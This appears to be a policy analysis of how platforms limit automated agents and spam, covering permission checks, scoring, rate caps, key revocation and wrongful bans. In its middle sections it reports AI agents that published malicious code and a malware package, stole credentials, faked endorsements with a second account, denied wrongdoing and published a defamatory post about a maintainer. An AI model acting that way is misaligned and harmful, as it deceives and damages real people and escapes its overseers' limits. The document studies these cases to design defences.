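Instructions that did both still let through 4 of 36 changes. The researchers then added a check to the tool that saves the settings, to block any change to the protected ones. Agents tried to make a forbidden change in 65 of 167 runs across two models, and the check blocked every attempt. Counting the attempts was important because a safeguard that no agent tested would also have zero failures.

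The check covers only that one tool. An agent that can run commands on the computer could rewrite the settings file directly, and the program let agents turn on that ability themselves. Hossain and Mahmud therefore warn operators who rely on the check not to give their agents command access. The test was also small, with six wordings of each kind of request. But its main lesson, that limits should be stored where the agent can't change them, is easy to apply elsewhere. For example, a spending cap that a user can raise on a website won't restrain an agent that controls the user's signed-in browser, unless the site requires fresh proof of identity before raising the cap.

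### Scores and separate conditions

Some proposals base an agent's freedom on its reputation. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest mandatory oversight and caps on transaction value for agents that have earned little trust, and minimal intervention for agents with a strong reputation. They note that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. The paper, a proposal from Google DeepMind, doesn't test the scheme.

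A typical scoring rule multiplies each risk signal by a weight, adds the results and refuses the action if the total reaches a threshold. Zabolotnii (2026) objects in *Trust Is Not a Score* that a single total lets good results in one area make up for a dangerous result in another. In one company's introductory example, a system quarantines any message that scores 0.6 or more. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for someone's password scores only 0.38 if nothing else about it is suspicious, so it gets through.

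His alternative is a list of conditions, all of which the agent must meet before it may act. A condition that nobody has checked counts as failed. A score can still reduce the agent's freedom, but even an excellent score doesn't exempt it from any condition.

Zabolotnii compared the scoring rule with the list of conditions on 174 invented cases in which a coding agent wanted to change a file. With the example's original weights and threshold, the scoring rule allowed 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked. After he adjusted it using the correct answers, it matched the list of conditions on every case. When signals are either on or off, the two methods always agree if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, because any one signal then blocks the action. On 124 further cases written by another company's AI model, each method allowed 35 of the 79 changes it should have blocked,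 because neither had a detector for the problem.

The real danger is a badly designed score, and separate conditions mainly make that mistake harder to make. For ordinary spam, a platform has many weak signals and no decisive one, so it has to combine them into a score, and a mistake does little harm. For rare actions that could do great damage, such as changing where a shop's payments go, a condition is safer. X's cryptocurrency lock works this way. A celebrity's account may have ten years of good behaviour, and a score that gave full credit for that history would help a thief who had just stolen the account.

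### Probing for the threshold

An operator can learn a platform's thresholds by risking a few accounts. Suppose a platform restricts any account that exceeds a daily post limit, set somewhere between 1 and 1,000. The operator tries 500 posts with one account, then 250 or 750 with the next depending on the result, and finds the exact limit with about ten accounts. If accounts cost 10 cents each, the search costs about $1, and the operator's other accounts can then post just below the limit.

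Spammers can be persistent. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said in July 2026 that one spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months as X blocked each one, according to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*.

The platform can make probing harder by giving each account a slightly different threshold. If thresholds vary evenly between 30 and 60 posts a day, an operator who wants 95% of their accounts to escape restriction has to keep each one below about 32. Honest users would then face unequal limits, which are hard to explain. The platform could also wait and restrict many accounts together, so that the operator can't tell which action triggered the restriction. In one sweep, X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to write replies. But harmful accounts continue to post during the wait, so waiting suits spam better than fraud.

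### False reports and crowded queues

If a platform automatically restricts accounts after a set number of complaints, people can silence others by filing complaints. If the threshold is ten complaints and accounts cost 10 cents each, anyone can buy ten accounts and silence a critic for $1. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same attack in a market where agents hire one another. A customer falsely reports that a rival's agent failed, in order to damage its reputation.

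A likelihood ratio shows how much weight such reports deserve. If groups of new accounts report innocent people as often as harmful ones, their reports have a ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the score. The platform can also count reports from linked accounts as one, and use reports to trigger a review or a mild restriction but never an automatic suspension. Tomašev and colleagues propose requiring a deposit from customers who dispute a finished task. That could work between businesses, but on a social network it would discourage victims from reporting abuse.

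An operator can also overwhelm the moderators who review held posts. Ten moderators who each check 60 posts an hour can review 600, so if an operator's agents submit 2,000 suspicious posts an hour, the queue grows by 1,400 every hour. If the platform automatically published posts after a day without review, many of the operator's posts would appear unchecked. Zabolotnii argues that when a required review misses its deadline, the action should wait or stop. To protect innocent users from long delays, the platform would then need to cap the number of posts each account can have in the queue, much as GitHub caps open pull requests.

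### Keys that outlive a suspension

An account's access keys may still work after a platform suspends the account, depending on how its servers check keys. If a server looks up each key in a central list every time someone uses it, a cancelled key stops working immediately. To save time, a server can instead issue a signed key with an expiry date and check only the signature and the date. That key works until it expires, even if the account has been suspended.

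The damage an agent can still do after a suspension depends on how long its key lasts. An agent allowed 20 posts an hour can make up to 480 more if its key is valid for a day, but at most five if the key lasts 15 minutes. The agent's software has to renew shorter keys more often, and the platform can refuse the renewal. For dangerous actions, such as publishing software, the platform can check the central list every time. Tomašev and colleagues recommend giving agents in high-stakes settings access only when they need it and only for the duration of the task.

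Subagents may hold their own keys, so in the earlier example of a family of 156 agents, cancelling only the original agent's key could leave 155 running. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should pass on only the permissions a subagent needs, and that a sudden fall in reputation or a sign of suspicious behaviour should cancel the active keys throughout the chain. The system therefore has to record which key each subagent's key came from.

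Approvals can go out of date in the same way. A moderator might approve a harmless post that the agent then edits to add a scam link before it appears. Under Zabolotnii's scheme, an approval applies only to the exact version the reviewer examined and lapses if the content or the rules change. The system also rechecks every condition immediately before the action takes effect, so an account that lost its permissions an hour ago can't use an approval from the day before.

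## Harm that stays under the limits

An agent that needs only one action to do harm can finish before a rate limit or a tightened permission has any effect. In 2026, agents did serious damage, or nearly did, with very few actions on a code host, a package registry and a blog.

### The AI Security Institute's live-internet runs

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had to break into a simulated network and find hidden data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one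 of its 35 runs.

In the worst run, a Mythos 5 agent mistook a stranger's open-source project on GitHub for part of the exercise. It submitted a pull request containing malicious code, then opened a second account and posed as an independent user who had checked the code. It also emailed two maintainers under invented names. The timeline from AISI's technical report, which Willison reproduces, covers 34.5 hours.

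Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, publicly warned that the code was malicious, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent altered the code and denied that it was malicious, and its second account supported the denial. Demir told Reuters that the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion until he tested the code in an isolated environment. The maintainer then rejected the code.

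Even a cap of one open pull request per contributor would not have stopped this attack. The agent's comments were replies in a single discussion, so a rate limit set for people would hardly have restricted them either. If GitHub had known that one operator controlled both accounts, it could have labelled them, and the fake endorsement would have lost its value. GitHub's temporary limit on people with no accepted code in a project would also have blocked both accounts, but it would have blocked honest newcomers too.

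GitHub suspended one agent's account during the tests, and the agent appealed. Suspending an account had limited effect because agents could open others. One agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and followed them.

In July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic three days after the activity began, and staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI could have restricted the agents most directly by letting them send data only to a list of approved sites. It is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

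An ordinary limit on how much text the agents could process did help. A reader's summary of the technical report, posted under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), attributes the agents' failure partly to reaching this limit and partly to human vigilance and platform defences. A fixed limit restricts an agent whatever it is doing, but it would not have helped if the maintainer had accepted the code on the first day.

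AISI warns that it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is outside these unusual test conditions. It also can't say how far the agent recognised that the people were real.

### A package on the Python registry

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that a Mythos 5 agent had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software packages, during a test. The agent had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

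The agent used one PyPI account and published one package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The agent obtained the company's credentials and used them to enter more of its systems.

PyPI requires new users to verify an email address and turn on two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password, before they can manage projects (PyPI, *2FA Enforcement for New User Registrations*, 2023). These rules do more to protect accounts from thieves than to keep out dishonest owners. The email check slowed the agent down, because it needed a phone number to get an email address and it tried and failed to get money for the number. Eventually it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Even a small registration fee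 might have stopped the agent, since it couldn't pay for a phone number.

PyPI also limits how many new projects an account can create. A user named pace reached this limit while releasing a set of 23 packages and asked for a temporary exemption in *Request*, a post on Python's discussion forum. The agent published only one package.

PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. Anthropic learned of it much later, when it reviewed the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The total volume of activity would not have revealed so few cases. Anthropic says the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked this behaviour, but this is the company's own assessment.

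### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library. In February 2026 he closed a pull request from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires every contribution to involve a person who understands the change. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then researched him and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. The agent linked to the post from the pull request, wrote a second post about the dispute, and later apologised.

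The agent did this with one GitHub account, one blog, one rejected pull request and a few pieces of writing, so no plausible cap on posts or pull requests would have prevented it. Its operator could have required it to ask before publishing anything about a named person, but had done nearly the opposite.

The operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh quotes their statement in a later post, which also appears in the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator claims not to have ordered the attack or read it before publication. When the agent reported comments on its pull requests, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first. After the attack drew criticism, the operator told it to "act more professional".

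Nobody has been able to verify this statement. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. Shambaugh also found that the attack appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. This is good evidence that software ran the account, but an operator could still have sent the agent an instruction during that time.

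The file that defined the agent's personality contained an instruction not to back down. The operator didn't know when that line had appeared, and the agent could edit the file. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no provider had a full record of what the agent was doing.

Nothing stopped the attack before publication. The operator left the agent running for six more days, and it kept sending code to other projects. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and the agent's GitHub account has since become inactive.

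### Slow activity from many accounts

An operator can also keep a large campaign under the limits by dividing it among enough accounts. If 1,000 accounts each make 5 posts a day, they publish 5,000 in total, but each uses only a tenth of X's daily limit of 50 original posts for unverified accounts.

Lowering the cap would achieve little. A cap of 25 posts a day would not affect these accounts. Lowering it to four would restrict many ordinary users and reduce the campaign only to 4,000 posts a day, and the operator could reverse that reduction by buying 250 more accounts.

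Spreading the posts out also makes each account harder to judge. Suppose a platform needs 50 posts from an account before it can tell the account is harmful. The table shows several ways to publish 5,000 posts a day.

| Posts per account per day | Accounts needed | Cost at 10 cents each | Days until detection | Posts published by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | $10 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | $100 | 10 | 50,000 |
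| 1 | 5,000 | $500 | 50 | 250,000 |

The slower campaigns cost more to start, but the operator pays the same fifth of a cent for each post published before detection, and the campaign lasts much longer. The platform can remove this advantage by examining the accounts together, since 1,000 accounts that each post 5 times a day produce 50 posts in about 15 minutes.

PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) describes a similar campaign from the summer of 2025, in which more than 250 accounts published 1,525 projects, or about six each. At one point someone registered 207 accounts in four hours. The projects contained no code, but they could confuse users and they took up the registry's resources. A per-account limit strict enough to stop the campaign would also have blocked the 23 packages that pace wanted to release. PyPI instead barred new registrations from the email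 provider the accounts shared.

### Volume harm and single-act harm

These campaigns cause harm in proportion to their volume, so halving the number of posts halves the harm. A maintainer who spends 20 minutes on each of 30 worthless pull requests loses ten hours, and a cap that lets through only three reduces the loss to one hour. Much of the strain on volunteers grows with volume in this way. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that maintainers of smaller projects feared becoming the next target because they have fewer people to deal with the submissions.

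With single-act harm, one success does nearly all the damage. A cap can still help if most attempts fail. If each attempt independently has a chance q of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

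Limiting an agent to 10 attempts instead of 100 therefore helps a lot if each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, as a fraudulent message to a stranger might, but hardly at all if each has a 50% chance. The malicious package was closer to the second case, since automated systems installed it soon after the agent published it.

If an act is likely to succeed at the first attempt, a platform needs to review it beforehand, delay its effects or be able to reverse them.

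Review protected the GitHub project because only its maintainers could add code. PyPI has no equivalent step, so the agent could publish without anyone's approval. But review depends on the reviewer's judgment, which the agent's second account was trying to influence. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A project could strengthen review by ignoring endorsements from new accounts and asking a second maintainer to approve code from strangers.

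Delay can work without a reviewer for every item. PyPI received the first report of a malicious release of the telnyx package 1 hour and 45 minutes after the upload, and quarantined the release 1 hour and 57 minutes after that report (PyPI, 2026). Reports from a group of trusted reporters triggered the quarantine automatically. Anyone who waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided this one.

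Programmers call this wait a dependency cooldown. Willison describes it as perhaps the best current defence, in the hope that someone else will notice an attack during the first few days. It can still work even if every programmer waits, because security companies run scanners that install packages immediately, which gives them time to find malware before other people install it. Those scanners need strong isolation, as shown by the case of the company that lost its credentials to the Mythos 5 agent.

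Reversing an agent's actions works best when the effects stay on the platform. A social network can delete a post and restore a hijacked account's settings. PyPI could remove the agent's package, but the stolen credentials would still be exposed, so the company would have to replace them. The post about Shambaugh stayed online even after the agent apologised, and deleting it would not have removed copies or changed the minds of people who had already read it.

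### When a limit buys time to notice

Even if a limit can't prevent a harmful act, it may slow an agent long enough for someone to notice. This works when the agent needs several steps to do harm, and when detection and response together take less time than those steps. Suppose an agent needs 40 comments to wear down a reluctant maintainer, and the platform takes three days to recognise the manipulation and suspend the accounts. Without a limit, the agent could finish in an afternoon. With a limit of five comments a day across all its accounts, the agent would need eight days, and the platform would stop it with 25 comments still to go. If one comment were enough, the limit would make no difference.

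A temporary suspension can give operators time to respond to a mass attack. In March 2024, PyPI's operators suspended new registrations and new projects for almost 11 hours to deal with a malware campaign, according to Python Infrastructure's *PyPI New User Registration and New Project Creation Temporarily Suspended* (2024). The suspension interrupted the attackers because they needed to keep uploading, but it would not have removed packages that people had already installed.

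Limiting downloads of a malicious package can reduce the number of systems that run it before the registry quarantines it, even when the agent uploads only one package and so stays under the upload limit. Suppose people would download the package 1,000 times an hour and the registry takes 3.7 hours to quarantine it, about as long as in the telnyx case. The package would be downloaded about 3,700 times. If the registry allowed only 50 downloads an hour until scanners had checked the package, it would be downloaded 185 times.

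The extra time is useful only if someone is watching and willing to act. Nobody at AISI noticed the agents' activity for three days, so delaying them by a few hours would probably have changed little. Anthropic found all three of its incidents in late July, although the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either. In the matplotlib case, the operator knew about the attack and still let the agent run for almost a week.

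## Costs to legitimate users and useful agents

Any limit strict enough to hinder a harmful agent also hinders some people who have done nothing wrong. Daily caps restrict people who post a lot, waiting periods restrict newcomers, identity checks restrict people who have no phone or need to stay anonymous, and automatic suspensions can take away anyone's account.

### Prolific posters

When X limited unverified accounts to 50 original posts a day in May 2026, it mainly restricted people who comment on events as they happen. Someone who posts every three minutes during a three-hour match makes 60 posts. Marcus Spears, an American football analyst at ESPN, reached the cap a few months later. EssentiallySports' *WTF, Man!* reports that X offered him higher limits in an error message if he subscribed, which he compared to having to buy minutes.

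X also divides the daily limit into half-hourly limits and may lower its limits temporarily when the site is busy, according to Kumari. Big matches and breaking news make the site busy, so the limits could tighten just when live commentators most want to post.

The Tab's *Twitter just introduced two new rules for normal unverified accounts* (2026) quotes a user who said they couldn't post for 15 hours, although they had made far fewer than 50 posts the day before. The daily cap may not explain this. Users also received messages saying their requests looked automated, and PiunikaWeb (2026) found that paying subscribers got these messages too. Some people who blamed the cap had probably run into an overly sensitive spam filter.

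Social Media Today expects X's cap on daily posts to have little effect on regular users because 80% of people on X never post. But PiunikaWeb puts X's monthly users at 550 million or more, so if 20% of them post and only one poster in 1,000 reaches the cap, it would restrict at least 110,000 people. Many of them may have large audiences, since Indulgexpress' *X limits daily posts for unverified users amid spam crisis* expects the cap to affect journalists, fan accounts and meme pages most.

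Some users accused X of "putting free speech behind a paywall", while a minority were content with the cap. The free allowance is more than most people use, which weakens the accusation. But X's Premium subscription also boosts subscribers' replies, as well as letting them post more. heise points out that the cheapest subscription doesn't include a checkmark, so X might still treat those subscribers as unverified.

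### Newcomers and people who can't supply proof

X also restricts very fast replies. According to Kahawatungu's *X Algorithm Update*, which describes X's published code, X can label a reply as "fast reply spam" if it appears too soon after a post that didn't mention the replier. For 30 days, X then keeps the reply out of its main recommended feed and doesn't notify the person who received it. X exempts accounts that it trusts or that have enough followers. This exemption has a purpose, since small accounts are more likely to be bots, but replying to popular posts is one of the few ways for a newcomer to get noticed.

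Identity checks exclude people who can't supply the proof. According to Jacobs, besides passkeys and face scans, Reddit may require government identity documents in places with age or identity laws, such as the UK and Australia. A person who uses Reddit on a library computer may have no device that can store a passkey, and a recent migrant may have no accepted document. Little evidence exists on how many honest users fail such checks. Reddit keeps the number down by checking only accounts that look automated.

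The cost of a phone number slowed the Mythos 5 agent that published malware on PyPI because the agent had no money, but that cost also stops people with no money.

People who need anonymity have to trust the platform or its supplier. Reddit's chief executive says the best long-term solution would ideally need no identity document. Someone hiding from a violent former partner can't easily verify Reddit's promise not to learn who they are, and may decide not to post. Paying for a subscription can also reveal who they are, since a bank card usually carries its owner's name. Anonymous credentials could help, but those that can enforce a limit over many uses are still experimental.

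Rules against automation can put disabled users at risk of suspension. Someone who can't use a mouse might ask an agent to scroll through X, like posts and write replies on the ordinary website. X's rules for developers forbid automated likes with "no exceptions", and using software to operate the site through a browser can lead to permanent suspension. Dictation can also look automated. Documented suspensions for these reasons are hard to find, but such mistakes would be difficult to identify if a platform doesn't explain its suspensions.

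### Researchers and useful bots

X's rules allow bots that post earthquake warnings, weather forecasts or match scores. Each bot must carry an "Automated" label, name its operator and link to an account that a person manages. It may reply only to people who contacted it first, and its operator needs X's approval before the bot posts replies written by AI.

Most alert services can easily meet these conditions. The daily cap may be a bigger problem, because X also applies its limits to posts made through its programming interface. An unverified earthquake account would have to stop after 50 posts a day, possibly during a long series of aftershocks. Its operator could subscribe, but a volunteer running separate accounts for 20 regions might need 20 subscriptions.

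Researchers face limits on sharing data. Under X's standard rules, a developer may give one recipient at most 50,000 complete posts a day. Sending a colleague 10 million posts, about the number of messages used in the study of forwarding in Brazilian WhatsApp groups, would take 200 days. A team can instead share up to 1.5 million post IDs every 30 days, but the recipient has to download the posts again and will miss any that users have deleted. X says academics may qualify for different limits, and it has special provisions for research under the EU's Digital Services Act.

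### Wrongful bans and refused appeals

A mistaken ban harms a user far more than a cap does. In March 2026, Meta told Camille Hanson that she had broken its rules on fraud and that it had marked her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion. She and her husband used them to run an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. She appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't request another review. Constantin (2026) relays this case in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, from a New York Times report published in July.

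Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent Meta her identity documents and complained to a US regulator, but nothing worked until the Times intervened. WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook?* reports that two other users whom Meta accused of similar offences regained their accounts after a television station contacted the company.

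Reports of mistakes like these continued after July. In September, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a Facebook account she had held for 20 years. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) relays press reports that Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal and that only chatbots answered her.

Meta says its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says that older tools banned all five accounts the Times asked about, so those cases aren't evidence against the new tools. But we can't tell from the 13% figure how many people lose their accounts by mistake. If the figure is per decision, and the new tools make twice as many decisions as the staff did, total mistakes would rise by 74%.

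More than 60,000 people had signed a petition by July asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals, but the number of signatures doesn't show how many bans were wrongful. The group that started the petition also offers account recovery services, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), so it may benefit from the publicity. A better measure would be the share of randomly sampled bans that careful reviewers overturn.

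In March 2026, many users complained that X had suspended them for "inauthentic behaviors" when they had done little more than like or repost. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that a bug in a spam filter had wrongly flagged some accounts for about 12 hours and that X had reinstated 99% of those affected. PiunikaWeb's report of his statement doesn't include the number of accounts affected. If it was 100,000, then 1,000 remained suspended, though some of those may have deserved it.

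Users who appealed to X describe a much less orderly process. Some received refusals almost instantly, and several regained their accounts only after about five appeals. One person had sent 23 and was still waiting. These reports come from help forums, so they overrepresent difficult cases. But if an identical appeal succeeds on the fifth attempt, the first four probably didn't get a careful review.

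Even a low error rate can affect many legitimate users when a platform suspends accounts in large numbers. X told British MPs that it had suspended about 800 million accounts in 12 months for manipulation and spam. If one in 1,000 of those suspensions was wrong, X suspended about 800,000 legitimate accounts.

In June, Meta's Oversight Board, an independent panel that Meta funds, examined an account ban for the first time. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), it upheld the ban because the user had threatened a journalist, but expressed concern about how Meta disables accounts. Its proposals include telling users which rule they broke and whether software made the decision, and letting them track their appeals. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* says the Board treated this as a test case and made no formal recommendations.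 SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that Instagram also needs penalties milder than a permanent ban, which would make each enforcement mistake less harmful.

### Whether to limit agents or block them

Sites that block all automated visitors also block useful agents. Bandara and colleagues argue for rate limits using an "agent-as-human-proxy principle", under which an agent should have the same access as the person it represents. An anonymous reader's agent could browse within a rate limit, and a subscriber's agent could read whatever the subscriber had paid for. Companies that collect pages to train AI models would need a licence.

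Each request would include the agent's identity, whom the agent represents and why it is requesting the page. A cryptographic signature would make the identity harder to fake, but it wouldn't prove the stated purpose was true. An agent could claim to be reading for one person and pass the pages to a company that trains models.

Site owners can answer that they pay to serve automated visits that bring them almost nothing. According to Cloudflare figures that Bandara and colleagues cite, Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages in mid-2025 for every visitor it sent to a site, while OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. This is a good reason to charge or block crawlers that collect pages in bulk, but a weaker reason to block an agent that reads one page for one person.

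Agents that contribute to a site mainly take up other people's time, and if each agent had its own allowance, one person could take up much more of it by starting more agents. The proxy principle gives an agent only its owner's rights, which suggests that the owner and all their agents should share one allowance instead. GitHub's cap on open pull requests already works this way within each repository.

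Sharing an allowance isn't enough in every case, because a project can have a good reason to refuse agents' contributions even when there are few of them. A volunteer may gladly spend an hour helping a beginner improve a flawed change, since the beginner may become a regular contributor, but the same hour spent on an agent's change may bring the project no further benefit.

### Favoured agents and paid exemptions

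A platform that decides which agents to admit can favour its own. X's rules forbid developers from training AI models on its data but make an exception for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. They also forbid developers from comparing X's performance with its competitors'. X must approve AI-written replies, so a company that wants to offer a rival to Grok on X needs permission from a business with an interest in refusing.

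GitHub has a similar conflict of interest because it sells Copilot. But it counts Copilot's pull requests toward its cap just as it counts those from other companies' agents, which shows a platform can apply a limit neutrally.

A platform can also profit by selling exemptions from its limits. In July 2023, well before its 2026 caps, X announced a daily limit on direct messages from unverified accounts. It presented the limit as a measure against spam and added "Subscribe today to send more messages" (Fortune, 2023). Charging for volume can deter spammers, but it also gives the platform a reason to set the free limit lower than spam control requires. A platform could reduce this incentive by giving higher limits to free accounts with a good record.

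### What weak limits cost

If limits are too weak, legitimate users can lose the whole site. Digg, a site where users vote on links, opened a public test version in January 2026 and closed it two months later. Chief executive Justin Mezzell blamed "an unprecedented bot problem" in a letter quoted in 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*. Spammers had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, so fake accounts there were more useful to them than the site's small audience would suggest. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own and outside suppliers' tools, but it could no longer trust that votes and comments were real.

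Digg gave another reason besides bots, saying in a post on X quoted by the Daily Dot that it hadn't found the right "product-market fit". Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) also mentions its difficulty competing with established platforms. The bot problem and the lack of product-market fit are hard to separate, because fake votes make a site that ranks links by votes much less useful.

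New sites are especially vulnerable to fake accounts because they have few members. If 1,000 fake accounts join a site with 10,000 real members, they make up 9% of its accounts, compared with 0.01% on a site with 10 million. A small site may therefore need stricter limits than a large one, although turning newcomers away does it more harm.

### Ways to lower the cost

Platforms can make limits less harmful to legitimate users without removing them.

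| Measure | Who benefits most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass list | Contributors whom a maintainer already trusts | Does nothing for strangers |
| Registered bot account | Operators of useful bots | Operators have to identify themselves |
| Higher limits earned by record | Prolific regular users | Newcomers wait, and spammers can buy old accounts |
| Notice of the limit reached | Anyone who reaches a limit, including an agent | Spammers learn the limit too |
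| Human appeal | People who lose an account by mistake | Takes staff time |
| Test area | Developers of new agents | Agents may behave differently with real people |

Telling users about a limit is probably the easiest remedy. A user who knows that a half-hourly limit has stopped them can wait, while one who gets a vague error may reinstall the app or file a pointless appeal. X has also begun to disclose restrictions that users might not otherwise notice. In August 2026 it gave them a way to check their posts for restrictions (Hutchinson, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, 2026). A month later it added information about possible restrictions to its performance report (Hutchinson, *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach*, 2026). Spammers can use the same information, but they can often find a simple post limit anyway by sacrificing a few cheap accounts.

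Having people review appeals costs more. If a platform removes 100,000 accounts a day, as Reddit does, and 2% of the account holders file appeals that each take ten minutes to review, it needs about 42 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. At X's reported rate of 800 million suspensions a year, a platform would need more than 900 reviewers under the same assumptions. Agents can also file appeals, as one did during the UK AI Security Institute's tests, so a platform would need to limit each account to one open appeal.

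Reviewers could start with the oldest accounts, since few spammers have one that has been active for 20 years. Some old accounts will have been stolen, but as Rodney's case shows, their real owners also need a person's help.

Developers could run a new agent in a test area, a copy of the platform with no human audience. This would reveal simple faults, such as endlessly repeated comments. The platform would have to isolate the area properly, since agents reached real systems in tests by both Anthropic and the AI Security Institute.

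### Replacing one cap with two tiers

A platform can sometimes stop more spam while restricting fewer legitimate posts. For example, a hypothetical social network has 100,000 legitimate accounts and 1,000 spam accounts, and it limits every account to 50 posts a day. It could instead limit accounts without a good record to 10 posts a day and accounts with a good record to 200.

| Accounts | Posts each tries to make per day | Posts blocked by one cap of 50 | Posts blocked by tiers of 10 and 200 |
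|---|---|---|---|
| 98,500 casual users | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 900 prolific users with a record | 80 | 27,000 | 0 |
| 100 useful bots with a record | 200 | 15,000 | 0 |
| 500 prolific newcomers | 20 | 0 | 5,000 |
| **All legitimate accounts** | | **42,000** | **5,000** |
| 900 spam accounts without a record | 200 | 135,000 | 171,000 |
| 100 spam accounts with a record | 200 | 15,000 | 0 |
| **All spam accounts** | | **150,000** | **171,000** |

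Compared with the single cap, the two tiers block 37,000 fewer legitimate posts and 21,000 more spam posts a day, but they move the burden to newcomers. The 500 prolific newcomers had no posts blocked under the single cap. Under the two tiers, they lose half of what they want to post until they build a record.

The advantage also depends on few spammers having accounts with a good record. If a share s of spam accounts have one, the average spam account can publish 10 × (1 − s) + 200 × s posts a day, which is more than the single cap of 50 when s is above about 21%. If spammers could buy that many old accounts, the platform could lower the upper limit from 200 to 100. The tiers would then let through less spam than the single cap as long as s stayed below 44%, but the 100 useful bots would together lose 10,000 posts a day.
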